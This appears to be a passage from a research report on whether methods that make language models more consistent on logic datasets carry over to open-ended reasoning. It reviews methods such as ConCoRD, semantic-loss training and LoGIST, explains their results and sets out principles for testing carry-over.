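# Testing whether methods that make language models more consistent on logic datasets also work on open-ended reasoning

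## Reliability, consistency and correctness

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, sometimes contradict themselves. A model may answer the same question differently on two occasions, change its answer when the user rewords the question, or affirm both a claim and its negation. Since about 2019 researchers have worked on consistency methods, which train a model, repair its answers or select among them so that the answers agree more often. Most tests of these methods used small sets of true-or-false facts or logic puzzles, where a program can check every answer. People often give models more open-ended tasks, such as reviewing a design or advising on a policy, where a good answer runs to several paragraphs and many different answers would be acceptable. A method that works on logic puzzles may or may not help with these tasks, and the field's vocabulary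 makes it hard to tell which kind of task a paper has tested.

### How a model produces an answer

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step it computes a raw score $z_i$ for every token in its vocabulary and turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Here $T$ is the temperature, a setting that the user or operator chooses. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, give a toy example of a customer-service system with four candidates for its next token: look up the order, escalate the case, ask for clarification, or deny the request. At temperature 1, their scores of 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0 become probabilities of 0.637, 0.202, 0.142 and 0.019. The software then draws a token at random with these probabilities, so more than a third of runs begin with something other than looking up the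 order. A temperature of 0.5 raises the probability of looking up the order to 0.869, and a temperature of 2 lowers it to 0.453. The drawn token is added to the text, and the model computes its next scores from the longer text. A long piece of reasoning contains thousands of draws, and one unlikely draw early on can affect everything after it.

A language model can give different responses to the same prompt even at temperature zero, where the software always takes the highest-scoring token. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 engineering article from the AI company Thinking Machines, Horace He describes sending the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to the model Qwen3-235B 1,000 times at temperature zero and getting 80 different responses. All 1,000 matched for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight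 as "New York City". The responses varied because computers round as they add, so the order of the additions affects the last digits of a score, and that order depends on how many other requests the server is handling. With software that fixed the order, all 1,000 responses were identical. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) points out that benchmarks and automated grading both rely on the assumption that temperature zero makes a run repeatable.

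A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions with a rule for scoring the answers. A judge is a language model that grades another model's answers, which is cheaper than human grading and brings errors of its own. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller set of chosen examples. Its supervised form adjusts the model's parameters $\theta$ to maximise

$$\sum_{(x,y)} \log p_\theta(y \mid x),$$

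the log-probability of the wanted answer $y$ to each prompt $x$, added up over the examples. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, observe that this sum treats each example separately. Nothing in it ties the answer to one question to the answer to its negation.

### Reliability and the kinds of consistency

Accuracy is the share of a model's answers that are correct. Reliability is how dependably a model gives correct answers across repeated runs, rewordings and related questions. Two models with the same accuracy can differ greatly in reliability. Suppose two models each have 80% accuracy and answer every question five times. The first always fails on the same fifth of the questions, so it gets the other 80% right all five times. The second has an independent 20% chance of error on each answer, so it gets only about 33% of the questions right all five times ($0.8^5$).

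Other authors use "reliability" differently. *Measuring Reliability of Large Language Models through Semantic Consistency* (Raj, Rosati and Majumdar, 2022) uses it to mean agreement across paraphrases, and reports this alongside accuracy. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) takes a broader sense from safety engineering that also excludes accuracy.

Consistency is agreement among a model's own answers, whether or not they are correct. The literature has no settled definition. *Consistency in Language Models* (Novikova, Anderson and colleagues, 2025) surveys the field and finds many narrow definitions, some of which contradict each other. Pres and colleagues proposed a general form that helps to sort them: whenever some relation holds between two questions, a corresponding relation should hold between their answers.

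The simplest kind of consistency is repeat consistency, which means giving the same answer each time the same question is asked. *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) measured it by repeatedly asking a model the same multiple-choice question. The result depends on the temperature. Novikova and colleagues warn that a high setting forces the model to output tokens it would not normally produce and may exaggerate its inconsistency.

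Paraphrase consistency is agreement among answers to differently worded versions of one question. Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models*, gave models sentences to complete, such as "Seinfeld originally aired on" and "Seinfeld premiered on". A model that completes one with NBC and the other with ABC is inconsistent, but a model that gives the same wrong network both times is consistent, because the definition does not require answers to be correct. The test also depends on paraphrases that ask the same thing, and Raj, Rosati and Majumdar trained a separate model to remove those that did not. The 2021 definition covers only relations with a single right completion, a restriction that matters a good deal for open-ended work.

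A model is logically consistent when its answers to logically related questions don't contradict each other. The questions may be related by negation. The survey *Empowering LLMs with Logical Reasoning* (Cheng, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites the example of Llama 2 70B, a model from 2023, which answered "true" both when asked whether an albatross is an organism and when asked whether it is not. The questions may also be related by a chain of implication. *Enhancing Self-Consistency and Performance of Pre-Trained Language Models through Natural Language Inference* (Mitchell, Noh and colleagues, 2022) describes a question-answering model, Macaw, that agreed that a sparrow is a bird and that a bird has feet, but denied that a sparrow has feet.

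Raw scores on such tests can overstate a model's consistency, because some constraints are easy to satisfy by chance. Richardson, Anderson and colleagues (2026) correct for this in *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints* by rescaling scores so that chance counts as 0 and perfect satisfaction as 1. For example, one constraint requires a model to accept "alcohol" as a completion of both "When driving, it is not safe to drink" and "It is not true that when driving it is safe to drink", or of neither. Two of the four possible combinations of verdicts satisfy it, so chance yields 0.5, and a raw score of 0.6 becomes 0.2. On their tests, current models that had only been through pre-training (the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text) did poorly, and larger models satisfied certain constraints less often than smaller ones.

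An invented example shows how consistency and correctness differ. An engineer gives a model the drawings of a bridge that fails the safety code. She asks whether the design is safe and whether it is unsafe, wording each question two ways, and asks each version five times, for a total of 20 answers. The table below shows how many times out of five each of four imaginary models answers "yes" to each version. The correct answer is "no" to the first two and "yes" to the last two.

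| Model | Is it safe? | Does it meet the code? | Is it unsafe? | Does it fail the code? | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent, right | 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 20 of 20 |
| Consistent, wrong | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 of 20 |
| Inconsistent, mostly right | 0 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 17 of 20 |
| Inconsistent, mostly wrong | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 3 of 20 |

The model with 17 correct answers fails on every kind of consistency. It splits two to three on whether the design meets the code, its verdict changes when the question is reworded, and some of its runs approve a design that others reject. The engineer is still far better off with it than with the perfectly consistent model that approves the bridge every time. Suppose a consistency method changes each model's minority answers to match its majority answer. Both the mostly right model and the mostly wrong one become fully consistent, but the first goes from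 17 correct answers to 20 and the second from 3 to 0.

A model can also be consistent in one way but not in another. A model that always answers "yes" is perfectly consistent across repeats and paraphrases, but it contradicts itself on every pair of opposite questions and gets 10 of the 20 questions right.

On questions like these, a contradiction shows that the model has made an error. If it says both that the bridge is safe and that it is unsafe, one answer must be wrong, and we can tell this without an answer key. But consistency does not show that a model is correct, since a model that always approves the bridge is consistent even when the bridge is unsafe. Cheng and colleagues' claim that logically consistent models "can be directly verified for correctness without requiring complicated benchmarks" is therefore too strong.

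### Two meanings of "self-consistency"

The term "self-consistency" has caused more confusion than any other in this literature. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, gave the name to a voting procedure. The model works through a problem several times, the procedure sets the reasoning aside, and the most common final answer wins:

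$$\arg\max_a \sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathbb{1}(a_i = a),$$

where $a_i$ is the final answer of the $i$-th of $m$ runs.

Later the same year, Mitchell and colleagues used the word for a property of the model, namely that its answers to different questions imply compatible beliefs about the world. *Two Failures of Self-Consistency in the Multi-Step Reasoning of LLMs* (Chen, Phang and colleagues, 2023) likewise defines it to mean that no two of a system's statements contradict each other, and formally requires equivalent answers to equivalent prompts. Pres and colleagues still used it in 2026 to mean coherence across related inputs.

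The claim that "self-consistency improves reasoning" may mean only that taking a majority vote over a model's sampled answers raised a test score. Voting doesn't change the model, and it treats each question separately, so one vote on whether a bridge is safe and another on whether it is unsafe can both return "yes". Calling the procedure "majority voting" and the property "paraphrase consistency" or "logical consistency" avoids this confusion.

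### Three kinds of task

A structured logic dataset consists of questions with short answers and known logical relations to one another. In a typical item, given by Cheng and colleagues, the premises are that metals conduct electricity, insulators do not, anything made of iron is metal, and nails are made of iron. The question is whether the statement "Nails cannot conduct electricity" is true, false or unknown. The correct answer is "false". A program can compare a model's answer with the key, or with the model's answer to a related question, by matching one word.

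A short-answer task lets the model word its reply freely but has one correct answer. Wang and colleagues illustrate their method with a question about how many cars are in a car park if there are three and two more arrive. The model may reason at any length, and a program then extracts the number after "The answer is". Competition mathematics problems are far harder but usually have the same form.

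In an open-ended task, the answer is extended text, and many versions are acceptable, so no answer key covers them all. For example, an engineer might give a model the drawings and site survey of a footbridge and ask what is most likely to go wrong and what to change first. One answer could be that floods will wash the soil from under the foundations, and another that the welds are at risk of fatigue. Both may be good answers. A third answer, that the foundations are secure in any flood, would contradict the first, but the contradiction may be easy to miss if it is in a single clause on the second page.

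Because of this, a difference between two answers no longer always means that one is wrong, as it did with the yes-or-no questions. The Feynman texts are a mild example. They first differ where one has "Queens, New York" and the other has "New York City". A program that compares strings would count this as a disagreement, but a reader would not, since Queens is part of New York City. Researchers have long known about this problem. Wang and colleagues limited their vote to problems whose answers come from a fixed set, and thought it could extend to free text if someone found a good measure of whether two texts agree. Chen and colleagues wanted to know whether models could predict their own completions, and used multiple-choice questions because the same idea can be worded in so many ways.

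Published work does not label tasks according to these divisions. Cheng and colleagues use the label "free-form" for question-answering tasks whose only possible outputs are true, false and unknown. Mitchell and colleagues list "open-ended QA" among the settings for their method, but their example is "What is the capital of Afghanistan?" Papers on mathematics often call a problem "open-ended" only because it comes without answer options, even if its solution is a single number. A reported success on "open-ended" problems is therefore hard to interpret without looking at a sample question and checking how many different answers would earn full marks.

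The remaining question is whether methods carry over to tasks unlike those they were developed on, and in particular whether a method that lowers the rate of contradiction on structured data also makes a model more dependable in long, loosely specified reasoning. Pres and colleagues conjecture that it might, because training on instructions taught models to follow instructions in formats they had never met, and training for consistency could spread in the same way. They offer no experiment to test this. They also note that such training could instead teach a model to answer so cautiously that it never contradicts itself. An essay leaves much more room for this than a true-or-false question does. For example, "bridges of this type call for careful inspection" is compatible with almost anything else a model might write about the footbridge, but it gives the engineer no useful information.

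## How consistency methods work on structured logic data, and what they achieve there

A consistency method has to detect that two answers conflict and then change at least one of them. Both steps are easy on structured logic data. Some methods correct a model's answers without changing the model. Others train the model, either with a penalty for contradictions or with extra information that gives logically equivalent questions the same form. These methods have raised consistency scores, often by a lot. Accuracy has improved less reliably, and sometimes it did not improve at all when consistency did.

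### Repairing answers after the model has given them

Majority voting cannot detect a conflict between answers to different questions. ConCoRD, the method that Mitchell and colleagues introduced in 2022, targets exactly these conflicts. It works in four steps:

1. The model proposes one or more answers to each question in a batch, with a probability for each.
2. A small language model turns every question and answer into a statement, such as "Kabul is the capital of Afghanistan".
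3. A natural language inference model, which estimates whether one sentence implies or contradicts another, compares the statements two at a time.
4. A solver selects one answer per question, weighing the model's confidence in each answer against the conflicts between them.

The last step is a MaxSAT (maximum satisfiability) problem. Each condition has a weight, and because the conditions cannot all hold, the solver looks for the assignment of true and false that satisfies the greatest total weight. ConCoRD scores each combination of answers by multiplying together the odds $p/(1-p)$ of every selected answer, where $p$ is the answer's probability. It then multiplies the score by $1-q$ for each relation the combination breaks, where $q$ is the inference model's confidence in that relation. Taking logarithms turns this product into a sum of weights, which a standard solver can handle.

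Mitchell and colleagues give the example of a model whose top answer is "Tbilisi" for the capitals of both Afghanistan and Georgia. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model gives Tbilisi 0.6 and Kabul 0.4 for Afghanistan, and Tbilisi 0.8 and Atlanta 0.2 for Georgia. The inference model is 90% confident that Tbilisi cannot be the capital of both. Answering "Tbilisi" twice scores 1.5 × 4 × 0.1 = 0.6. Answering "Kabul" and "Tbilisi" scores 0.67 × 4 = 2.7, the highest of the four combinations, so the solver changes Afghanistan's capital to Kabul. The repair succeeds because the model was more confident in its correct answer than in its wrong one. If the two pairs of probabilities were swapped, the solver would keep Tbilisi for Afghanistan and change Georgia's capital to Atlanta, making the answers consistent but both wrong.

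The main test used BeliefBank, which has 12,636 simple test statements about 85 animals and plants, such as "a lion can drink liquids", and rules of the form "if something is A, it is B". Most of the statements are false, so a model that always answered "no" would have high accuracy. Researchers therefore score BeliefBank with F1, which combines the share of a model's "yes" answers that are right with the share of true statements it accepts, on a scale from 0 to 1. ConCoRD raised the F1 of Macaw-Large, a question-answering model with 770 million parameters, from 0.831 to 0.914. Consistency, the share of applicable rules that the answers satisfied, rose from 0.835 to 0.920. A larger version of Macaw improved by similar amounts.

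Consistency and correctness rose together here, except in one comparison. Mitchell and colleagues also ran the solver with BeliefBank's own hand-collected rules instead of the relations predicted by the inference model. With those rules, Macaw-Large had a consistency of 0.934, higher than with ConCoRD, but its F1, which measures correctness, was lower at 0.862.

The gains also shrank on less formulaic questions. On groups of related questions about photographs, ConCoRD raised the accuracy of two image models by 5.0 and 2.0 percentage points. On Natural Questions, which consists of questions people typed into Google, it raised a mid-sized model's score for word overlap with the reference answer from 0.314 to 0.328. Always choosing the best of the model's four candidate answers would have scored 0.393. For this test, the researchers also supplied a sentence from the document that contained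 the answer, so ConCoRD checked each candidate against a trusted text rather than the model's other answers.

Lin, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks*, use a graph to repair contradictory claims about order. They asked models to compare pairs of objects, for example by saying which of two people came first in history or which of two cities lies further north. They drew each answer as an arrow from the earlier object to the later one. If the arrows lead from A to B, from B to C and from C back to A, the model has contradicted itself. Their method finds groups of objects connected by such loops, ranks the objects in each group by how many arrows point at them, and removes or flips every arrow that points backwards in that ranking.

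Lin and colleagues also tried working in the opposite direction, from a consistent order towards the model's claims. Each object $i$ gets a position $x_i$ on a line, and each claim that $i$ comes before $j$ adds a penalty:

$$E_{ij} = \max(0,\; 1 + x_i - x_j)$$

The penalty is zero once $i$ is at least one unit before $j$. The algorithm shifts the positions step by step to reduce the total penalty. Points on a line always have an order, so the result cannot contain a loop, regardless of the model's answers.

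Both repairs guarantee consistency but not truth. When Lin and colleagues reversed a few claims at random in a correct ordering of US states, the second method recovered almost the whole order, but its errors grew roughly in proportion to the share of reversed claims. They also used the graph method to draw maps of the United States from models' repaired answers. The map from GPT-4o broadly resembled the real one. The map from Qwen2-7B, a much smaller model, was just as free of contradictions, but its states were scattered almost at random.

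### Training with a logical loss

Repair has to be run again on every new batch of answers. Calanzone, Teso and Vergari (2025), in *Logically Consistent Language Models via Neuro-Symbolic Integration*, instead trained models, which they call LoCo-LMs, to avoid contradictions. The method treats the probability that a model answers "yes" to a question such as "Is a daffodil a flower?" as the model's degree of belief in the corresponding statement. It then adds up the probabilities of all combinations of beliefs that satisfy a rule. Training reduces the semantic loss, which is the negative logarithm of that sum.

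Take the rule "A implies B", with A standing for "a daffodil is a flower" and B for "a daffodil is mortal". Three combinations satisfy it: both true, both false, and A false with B true. Only A true with B false breaks it. If we treat the two answers as independent, as the method does, the loss is

$$L = -\ln\big[\,1 - P(A)\,(1 - P(B))\,\big].$$

If a model assigns a probability of 0.9 to "a daffodil is a flower" (A) and 0.6 to "a daffodil is mortal" (B), the probability of satisfying the rule "if A, then B" is 1 − 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.64, and the loss is 0.45. Training can reduce the loss by raising P(B) to 0.95, which increases the probability of satisfying the rule to 0.955. Lowering P(A) to 0.1 works just as well, since 1 − 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.96, so a model can also become consistent by assigning a low probability to the true statement that a daffodil is a flower.

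Training pushes a model that already leans towards accepting both statements to accept the conclusion, B, and pushes a doubtful model to reject the premise, A. Differentiating the loss shows that it falls faster through raising P(B) when the two probabilities add up to more than 1, and through lowering P(A) when they add up to less. The usual consistency score does not penalise a model for rejecting the premise, because it counts a rule only if the model accepts A.

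Calanzone and colleagues deal with this by adding the known truth value of A to the rule. If A is true, the only combination that counts is both statements being true. The probability in the example is then 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54. Lowering P(A) to 0.1 reduces it to 0.06 and raises the loss from 0.62 to 2.81, so the model can no longer lower its loss by denying A. However, someone must know which premises are true, so the training signal now includes some of the correct answers as well as the rules of logic.

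The small training set came from 1,072 BeliefBank facts about seven entities: an albatross, an adder, an ant, an ape, a computer, a cypress and a daffodil. The researchers used the 796 facts that could serve as the "if" part of a rule. The main test used the same 12,636 facts about 85 entities as Mitchell and colleagues. The table gives results for Llama-2-7B, which has seven billion parameters. The average covers six scores, three of which are in the table. The last column measures fluency, and higher values are worse.

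| Training of Llama-2-7B | Facts (F1) | Implication consistency | Negation consistency | Average of six scores | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.27 | 0.45 | 0.34 | 0.41 | 52.3 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning on facts | 0.21 | 0.76 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 116.9 |
| Logical loss, negation only | 0.22 | 0.14 | 0.48 | 0.46 | 62.2 |
| Logical loss, implication only | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.66 | 67.2 |
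| Logical loss, all constraints | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 62.2 |

Training on all the constraints together raised the average from 0.41 to 0.80. A Llama-2 model with ten times as many parameters scored 0.55 without this training. The newer Llama-3.1-8B improved from 0.52 to 0.78.

Training a model on one constraint did not reliably make it consistent on the others. The model trained only on implication judged simple facts almost perfectly, yet its negation consistency was 0.01, meaning it gave a statement and its negation the same verdict 99% of the time. Training only on negation reduced implication consistency from 0.45 to 0.14. Since consistency did not carry over from implication to negation even within one dataset of one-sentence facts, there is little reason to assume it will carry over to an essay.

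Part of the improvement probably comes from learning the test's format. The researchers asked every question in four ways, to be answered with "true" or "false", "yes" or "no", "correct" or "incorrect", and "right" or "wrong". Before training, Llama-2-7B's F1 was 0.41 with the first pair of labels and only 0.03 with the last, although the model presumably had the same information about animals in both cases. After training on all the constraints, its F1 was between 0.73 and 0.80 with every pair.

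A consistency score can be misleading by itself. Ordinary fine-tuning raised implication consistency from 0.45 to 0.76 but lowered F1 from 0.27 to 0.21. The problem was worse for Macaw-Large, which labelled almost everything false after ordinary fine-tuning on the 796 facts. Its F1 dropped to 0.03, but its answers still satisfied 72% of the applicable rules. With the logical loss, the same model reached an F1 of 0.96 and an implication consistency of 0.99, compared with 0.91 on both for ConCoRD.

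The logical loss beat ordinary fine-tuning only when labelled facts were scarce. When Calanzone and colleagues gave both methods 75% of the 1,072 facts, ordinary fine-tuning matched the logical loss on implication (0.98 each) and slightly beat it on F1. Ghosh, Hasan and colleagues (2025), in *Logical Consistency of Large Language Models in Fact-Checking*, also got good results without a special loss. They combined facts from large databases using "and", "or" and negation, then asked models whether the result was true, with the relevant database entries in the prompt. Ordinary fine-tuning raised consistency by 14% on average, and training on simple facts also helped with more complex combinations. However, they negated facts such as "the capital of Vietnam is Hanoi" by replacing Hanoi with another place instead of adding "not", which is an easier test than the one the implication-only model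 failed.

### How far the logical loss carried over

Calanzone and colleagues ran two further tests on less familiar material. One used ConceptNet, a large database of everyday knowledge. They trained Llama-2-7B on properties of six broad categories (human, dog, cat, mammal, car and boat) and tested it on 432 narrower ones, to see whether it would apply what it had learned about dogs, for example, to particular kinds of dog. The average score rose from 0.53 to 0.65, and F1 on facts rose from 0.21 to 0.72. But the score for reverse implication, which requires a model that rejects B to also reject A when A implies B, fell from 0.84 to 0.59.

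The other test used EntailmentBank, a set of 302 small proofs about school science. In one proof, "melting is a kind of phase change" and "the ice melts" lead to the conclusion that the mass of the ice will not change. These proofs are closer to ordinary reasoning than anything in BeliefBank. The researchers tested their BeliefBank-trained models on them without further training. The model trained on implication alone scored 0.98 at every proof depth from one to five steps, while the untrained model's score fell from 0.87 at one step to 0.63 at five.

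This result is weak evidence of carry-over, because a model that answers "yes" to everything gets a perfect score on EntailmentBank. Every statement in the dataset is true, and a proof counts as inconsistent only if the model accepts the premises and rejects the conclusion. With yes-or-no labels, the implication-only model answered "yes" to 2,557 of 2,635 statements and never answered "no"; the other 78 answers were invalid. The model trained only on negation, which should have had no advantage on a test of implication, also never answered "no" with these labels and scored 0.99. When the labels were "true" and "false", it scored between 0.03 and 0.05.

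The model trained on all the constraints sometimes answered "no", so its result is more informative. It scored about 0.68 at every proof depth, which is worse than the untrained model on proofs of one or two steps and better on proofs of three to five. Even this comparison is not very reliable, because the untrained model gave invalid answers to more than half of the statements when asked for "yes" or "no".

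The only check on free text was perplexity on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next token of an existing text. A value of 50 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 50 equally likely tokens. Llama-2-7B's perplexity worsened from 52.3 to 62.2 after training on all the constraints. Calanzone and colleagues conclude that their method does not harm fluency. That is generous given the 19% rise, although ordinary fine-tuning worsened perplexity far more. Perplexity on Wikipedia also doesn't measure the quality of the model's own writing, so the model's advice about a footbridge, for example, could get better or worse with no change in perplexity.

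### Giving equivalent questions the same form

*When Form Changes but Logic Doesn't* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, October 2026) presents LoGIST, which addresses a narrower problem. The same rule can take many forms, and a model may draw a conclusion from one form but not from another. For example, "If Carlos is good at soccer, he joins the club" is logically equivalent to "Either Carlos is not good at soccer or he joins the club", but a model may draw the conclusion from only one of them.

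The method translates each problem into a decision diagram, a kind of flow chart of yes-or-no questions that ends in "true" or "false". For the formula "($x_1$ or $x_2$) and $x_3$", the first question is whether $x_1$ is true. If it is, the next question is $x_3$, and the answer to that is the result. If $x_1$ is false, the next question is $x_2$. If $x_2$ is also false, the chart ends at "false", and if $x_2$ is true, the chart continues to $x_3$. Once the order of the questions is fixed and duplicate branches are merged, all equivalent formulas over the same facts produce the same chart. A separate neural network turns the chart into a list of numbers, which the language model can access while it processes the text of the problem.

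Liu and colleagues trained language models on 1,500 synthetic problems whose rules all had the "if … then" form. They then tested the models on 900 new problems in that form and on equivalent versions with double negatives, "either … or" rules, or a mixture, none of which appeared in training. Inconsistency is the share of problems on which the model's answer changes between the original and the rewritten version. For Llama-3.1-8B trained with PPO, a form of reinforcement learning that here rewarded correct final answers, LoGIST reduced inconsistency on the mixed versions from 30.6% to 13.9%. With GRPO, a related technique, inconsistency fell from 37.1% to 16.6%. With supervised training on worked solutions, it fell less, from 19.0% to 15.8%.

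Accuracy improved much less than consistency. With PPO, it rose from 61.8% to 64.2% on the mixed versions and fell from 71.0% to 70.8% on the originals. If these figures come from the same runs as the inconsistency rates, some of the new agreement must be on wrong answers. With LoGIST, the model gave the same answer to both versions of 86.1% of the problems. It was right on both versions of at most 64.2%, so it gave the same wrong answer to both versions of at least 21.9%. Without LoGIST, a similar calculation gives at most 18.3%.

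The gains carried over somewhat to problems from other sources. On FOLIO, a set of logic problems written by human experts, LoGIST raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy from 60.6% to 64.5% with PPO and from 62.1% to 65.0% with GRPO, after the researchers had trained the model on FOLIO's own training problems. But FOLIO's problems also have a fixed set of possible answers. LoGIST needs a decision diagram for each new problem, so it can't handle a question that nobody can translate into a formula. Simply describing the diagram in the prompt did not work. In the supervised setting, inconsistency on the mixed versions rose from 19.0% to 21.3%.

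### Where newer models stand

Most of these methods were tried on small or old models, and larger models now contradict themselves much less on simple material. Lin and colleagues scored models' inconsistency from 0%, where a model's claims fit a single order, to a theoretical maximum of 100%. When the models placed recent public figures such as Steve Jobs in time, DeepSeek-R1 scored 1.1%, OpenAI's o4-mini 3.7% and the small Llama-3-8B 27.0%. For obscure medieval writers and other figures from the distant past, DeepSeek-R1's score rose to 9.5% and o4-mini's to 14.7%. Missing knowledge probably explains much of this difference, since a model that does not know two dates has to guess both, and the guesses may not fit together. Size did not guarantee consistency, as Qwen3-235B, with 235 billion parameters, scored 63.0% on the recent figures.

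*Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models* (Gu and Chen, July 2026) isolates the effect of wording with 350 families of five questions. Each family has a basic question and four reformulations, such as a double negative ("Is it NOT the case that the ground is NOT wet?"), a version in the passive voice, or a contrapositive, which turns "if it rains, the ground is wet" into "if the ground is not wet, it is not raining". Without extended reasoning, GPT-5.4 answered 98.9% of the basic questions correctly but had a "family consistency" of 86.6%. The smaller GPT-5.4-mini had the same accuracy on the basic questions and a family consistency of 60.3%.

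A family counts as consistent only if all five answers are correct, so the measure is closer to reliability than to consistency as defined above. Some of the gap would appear even if every wording were equally hard, because a model with an independent 98.9% chance of answering each question correctly would get all five right in 94.6% of families. The rest arises because some wordings are harder. GPT-5.4-mini scored 98.7% on the passive voice but 72.4% on contrapositives, so changes to the logical form caused far more errors than changes to the style.

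Letting GPT-5.4 reason at length before answering left its family consistency unchanged at 86.6%, because two large changes offset each other. On nested negations, the score rose from 50% to 94%. On questions about "all" and "some", it fell from 92% to 20%, because the model answered "Cannot be determined" to 119 of the 250 questions and the answer key marked every one of these answers wrong. Some of this caution may be defensible, since "all dragons breathe fire" implies that some dragon breathes fire only if there are dragons, so it would be worth reading the questions before calling this a failure of logic. Either way, the test requires correct answers, so it penalises the kind of blanket caution that Pres and colleagues warned about. When Gu and Chen left out the "all" and "some" questions, family consistency with extended reasoning was 97.7%.

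Strong models already score very high on the older datasets. *LogiConBench* (2026), a benchmark paper submitted to the ICLR conference, reports accuracy above 95% for GPT-5 and Grok 4 Fast on BeliefBank, EntailmentBank and similar sets. A method that doubled Llama-2-7B's average score on BeliefBank could raise their scores only slightly, so repeating the experiment with them would tell us very little.

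The new benchmark generates harder problems automatically. Given a few statements and a true-or-false label for each, the best models could tell whether the labels led to a contradiction in 85–95% of cases. They did far worse when they had to list every consistent set of labels. GPT-5 gave a complete and correct list in 34% of cases on average, and most other models in fewer than 1%, partly because they left out combinations, repeated them or used the wrong format.

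A third task is a little closer to open-ended writing. Models had to write groups of new statements that could all be true together, and a program then checked the statements in symbolic form. Grok 4 Fast's consistency rate fell from 84% with two groups to 43% with five. The task is still far from free writing because the statements had to follow strict rules about which facts and connecting words to use, but the result suggests that contradictions become more common as a model has more claims to keep track of.

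*LogiConBench* also compares its scores with results in coding, mathematics, long documents and tool use, and reports correlations of 0.53 to 0.79 across the 14 models it tested. These correlations don't show that better logical consistency improves other work, because models that are stronger in general tend to do better on every benchmark, whether or not consistency has any effect. Finding out whether a consistency method helps requires comparing a model that uses it with an otherwise identical model that doesn't.

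### What the methods need from the data

All of these methods need information about how the questions are related. BeliefBank comes with a list of rules, Lin and colleagues could assume that dates and places have an order, and LoGIST starts from a formula. ConCoRD is the most flexible because it uses an inference model to predict the relations, but that model compares single sentences. Suppose one report on a footbridge says that floods will probably wash the soil from under its foundations, and another says that repairs can wait until spring. Whether they conflict depends on when the river floods, how deep the foundations are and how much risk the owner will accept. No list of rules covers this, and two engineers might disagree about it.

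The methods also need answers that are short and easy to change. The semantic loss uses the probability of a single word such as "yes". A two-page report has no equivalent, because the same opinion can be worded in many ways, each with a probability close to zero. During repair, a solver can change "yes" to "no" without having to change anything else, but if it reversed the conclusion of a report, the rest of the report would still argue for the old one.

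Finally, a program has to be able to score the result. Gu and Chen acknowledge that a test with three possible answers may miss inconsistency in open-ended reasoning. Even on logic problems, the final answer can be right when the reasoning is wrong. Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Dissecting Logical Reasoning in LLMs*, therefore checked whether each step followed from the ones before it, whether later steps used it, and whether it applied only one rule at a time. They found that training on solutions in ordinary language improved accuracy most, while training on solutions in logical symbols produced cleaner chains of steps. Scoring only the final "true" or "false" would have hidden the advantage of training on symbols, which matters for open-ended work such as a report on a footbridge, where most of what the engineer reads is the steps.

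## Designing a test of carry-over

A test of carry-over compares a model that uses a consistency method with one that does not, on tasks unlike those used to develop the method. Before running the test, researchers have to decide how different the tasks should be from the training data, what the method has to beat, which scores count and how many questions are enough. A mistake in any of these decisions can make the method appear to succeed or fail for unrelated reasons.

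### Stating the claim

"This method improves reasoning" is too vague to test. Suppose that researchers train a model on facts and rules about animals and plants. A claim that the training carries over could refer to any of five steps, each further from the training data than the one before:

1. New facts under the same rules. The model learned that sparrows are birds and therefore have feet, and the test is about herons.
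2. New rules. The training covered implication, and the test covers negation or a logical form that never appeared in training.
3. A new knowledge base. The facts come from another collection on another subject, such as school science, but the answers are still single words.
4. Documents with short keyed answers. The model reads an inspection report on a footbridge and says which support has eroded most.
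5. Open-ended answers graded by rubric. The model reads the same report and advises the owner what to do, and graders check the advice against a list of separate criteria.

A result at one step is weak evidence about the next. Calanzone and colleagues trained a model on implication alone, and it judged new facts almost perfectly but failed at the second step, negation.

A test can be closer to the training data than it looks. Calanzone and colleagues' ConceptNet experiment belongs with tests of new facts under the same rules, not tests on a new knowledge base, because they had trained the model on six of ConceptNet's own categories. Their EntailmentBank experiment, which involved no further training, belongs at the third step. Liu and colleagues reached the second step with rewritten rules that were not in the model's training data. Their FOLIO results are not carry-over, since they had trained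 the language model on FOLIO's own training problems. ConCoRD's small gain on questions typed into Google comes closest to the fourth step, and none of these experiments reached the fifth.

A clean test keeps the target subject out of the training data. In *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary*, Maniparambil, Karuvally and colleagues (2026) further trained a seven-billion-parameter model on four kinds of logic puzzle, with no mathematics problems at any stage, and then tested it on hard competition mathematics. They point out that an earlier project, Enigmata, mixed mathematics into its puzzle training, so nobody can tell how much of its improvement in mathematics came from the puzzles. Their own model's score on one problem set rose from 16% to 36%, but they counted a problem as solved if any of 32 attempts was right. This measures what the model can do at its best. A test of reliability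 would count only the problems it solves every time.

### Changing one thing at a time

A one-line question about an albatross and a request for advice about a footbridge differ in at least four ways: the size of the problem, its wording, its hidden logical structure (the pattern of inference it requires, which the wording may not reveal) and the format of the answer. If a method helps with the first but not the second, no one can tell which difference was responsible.

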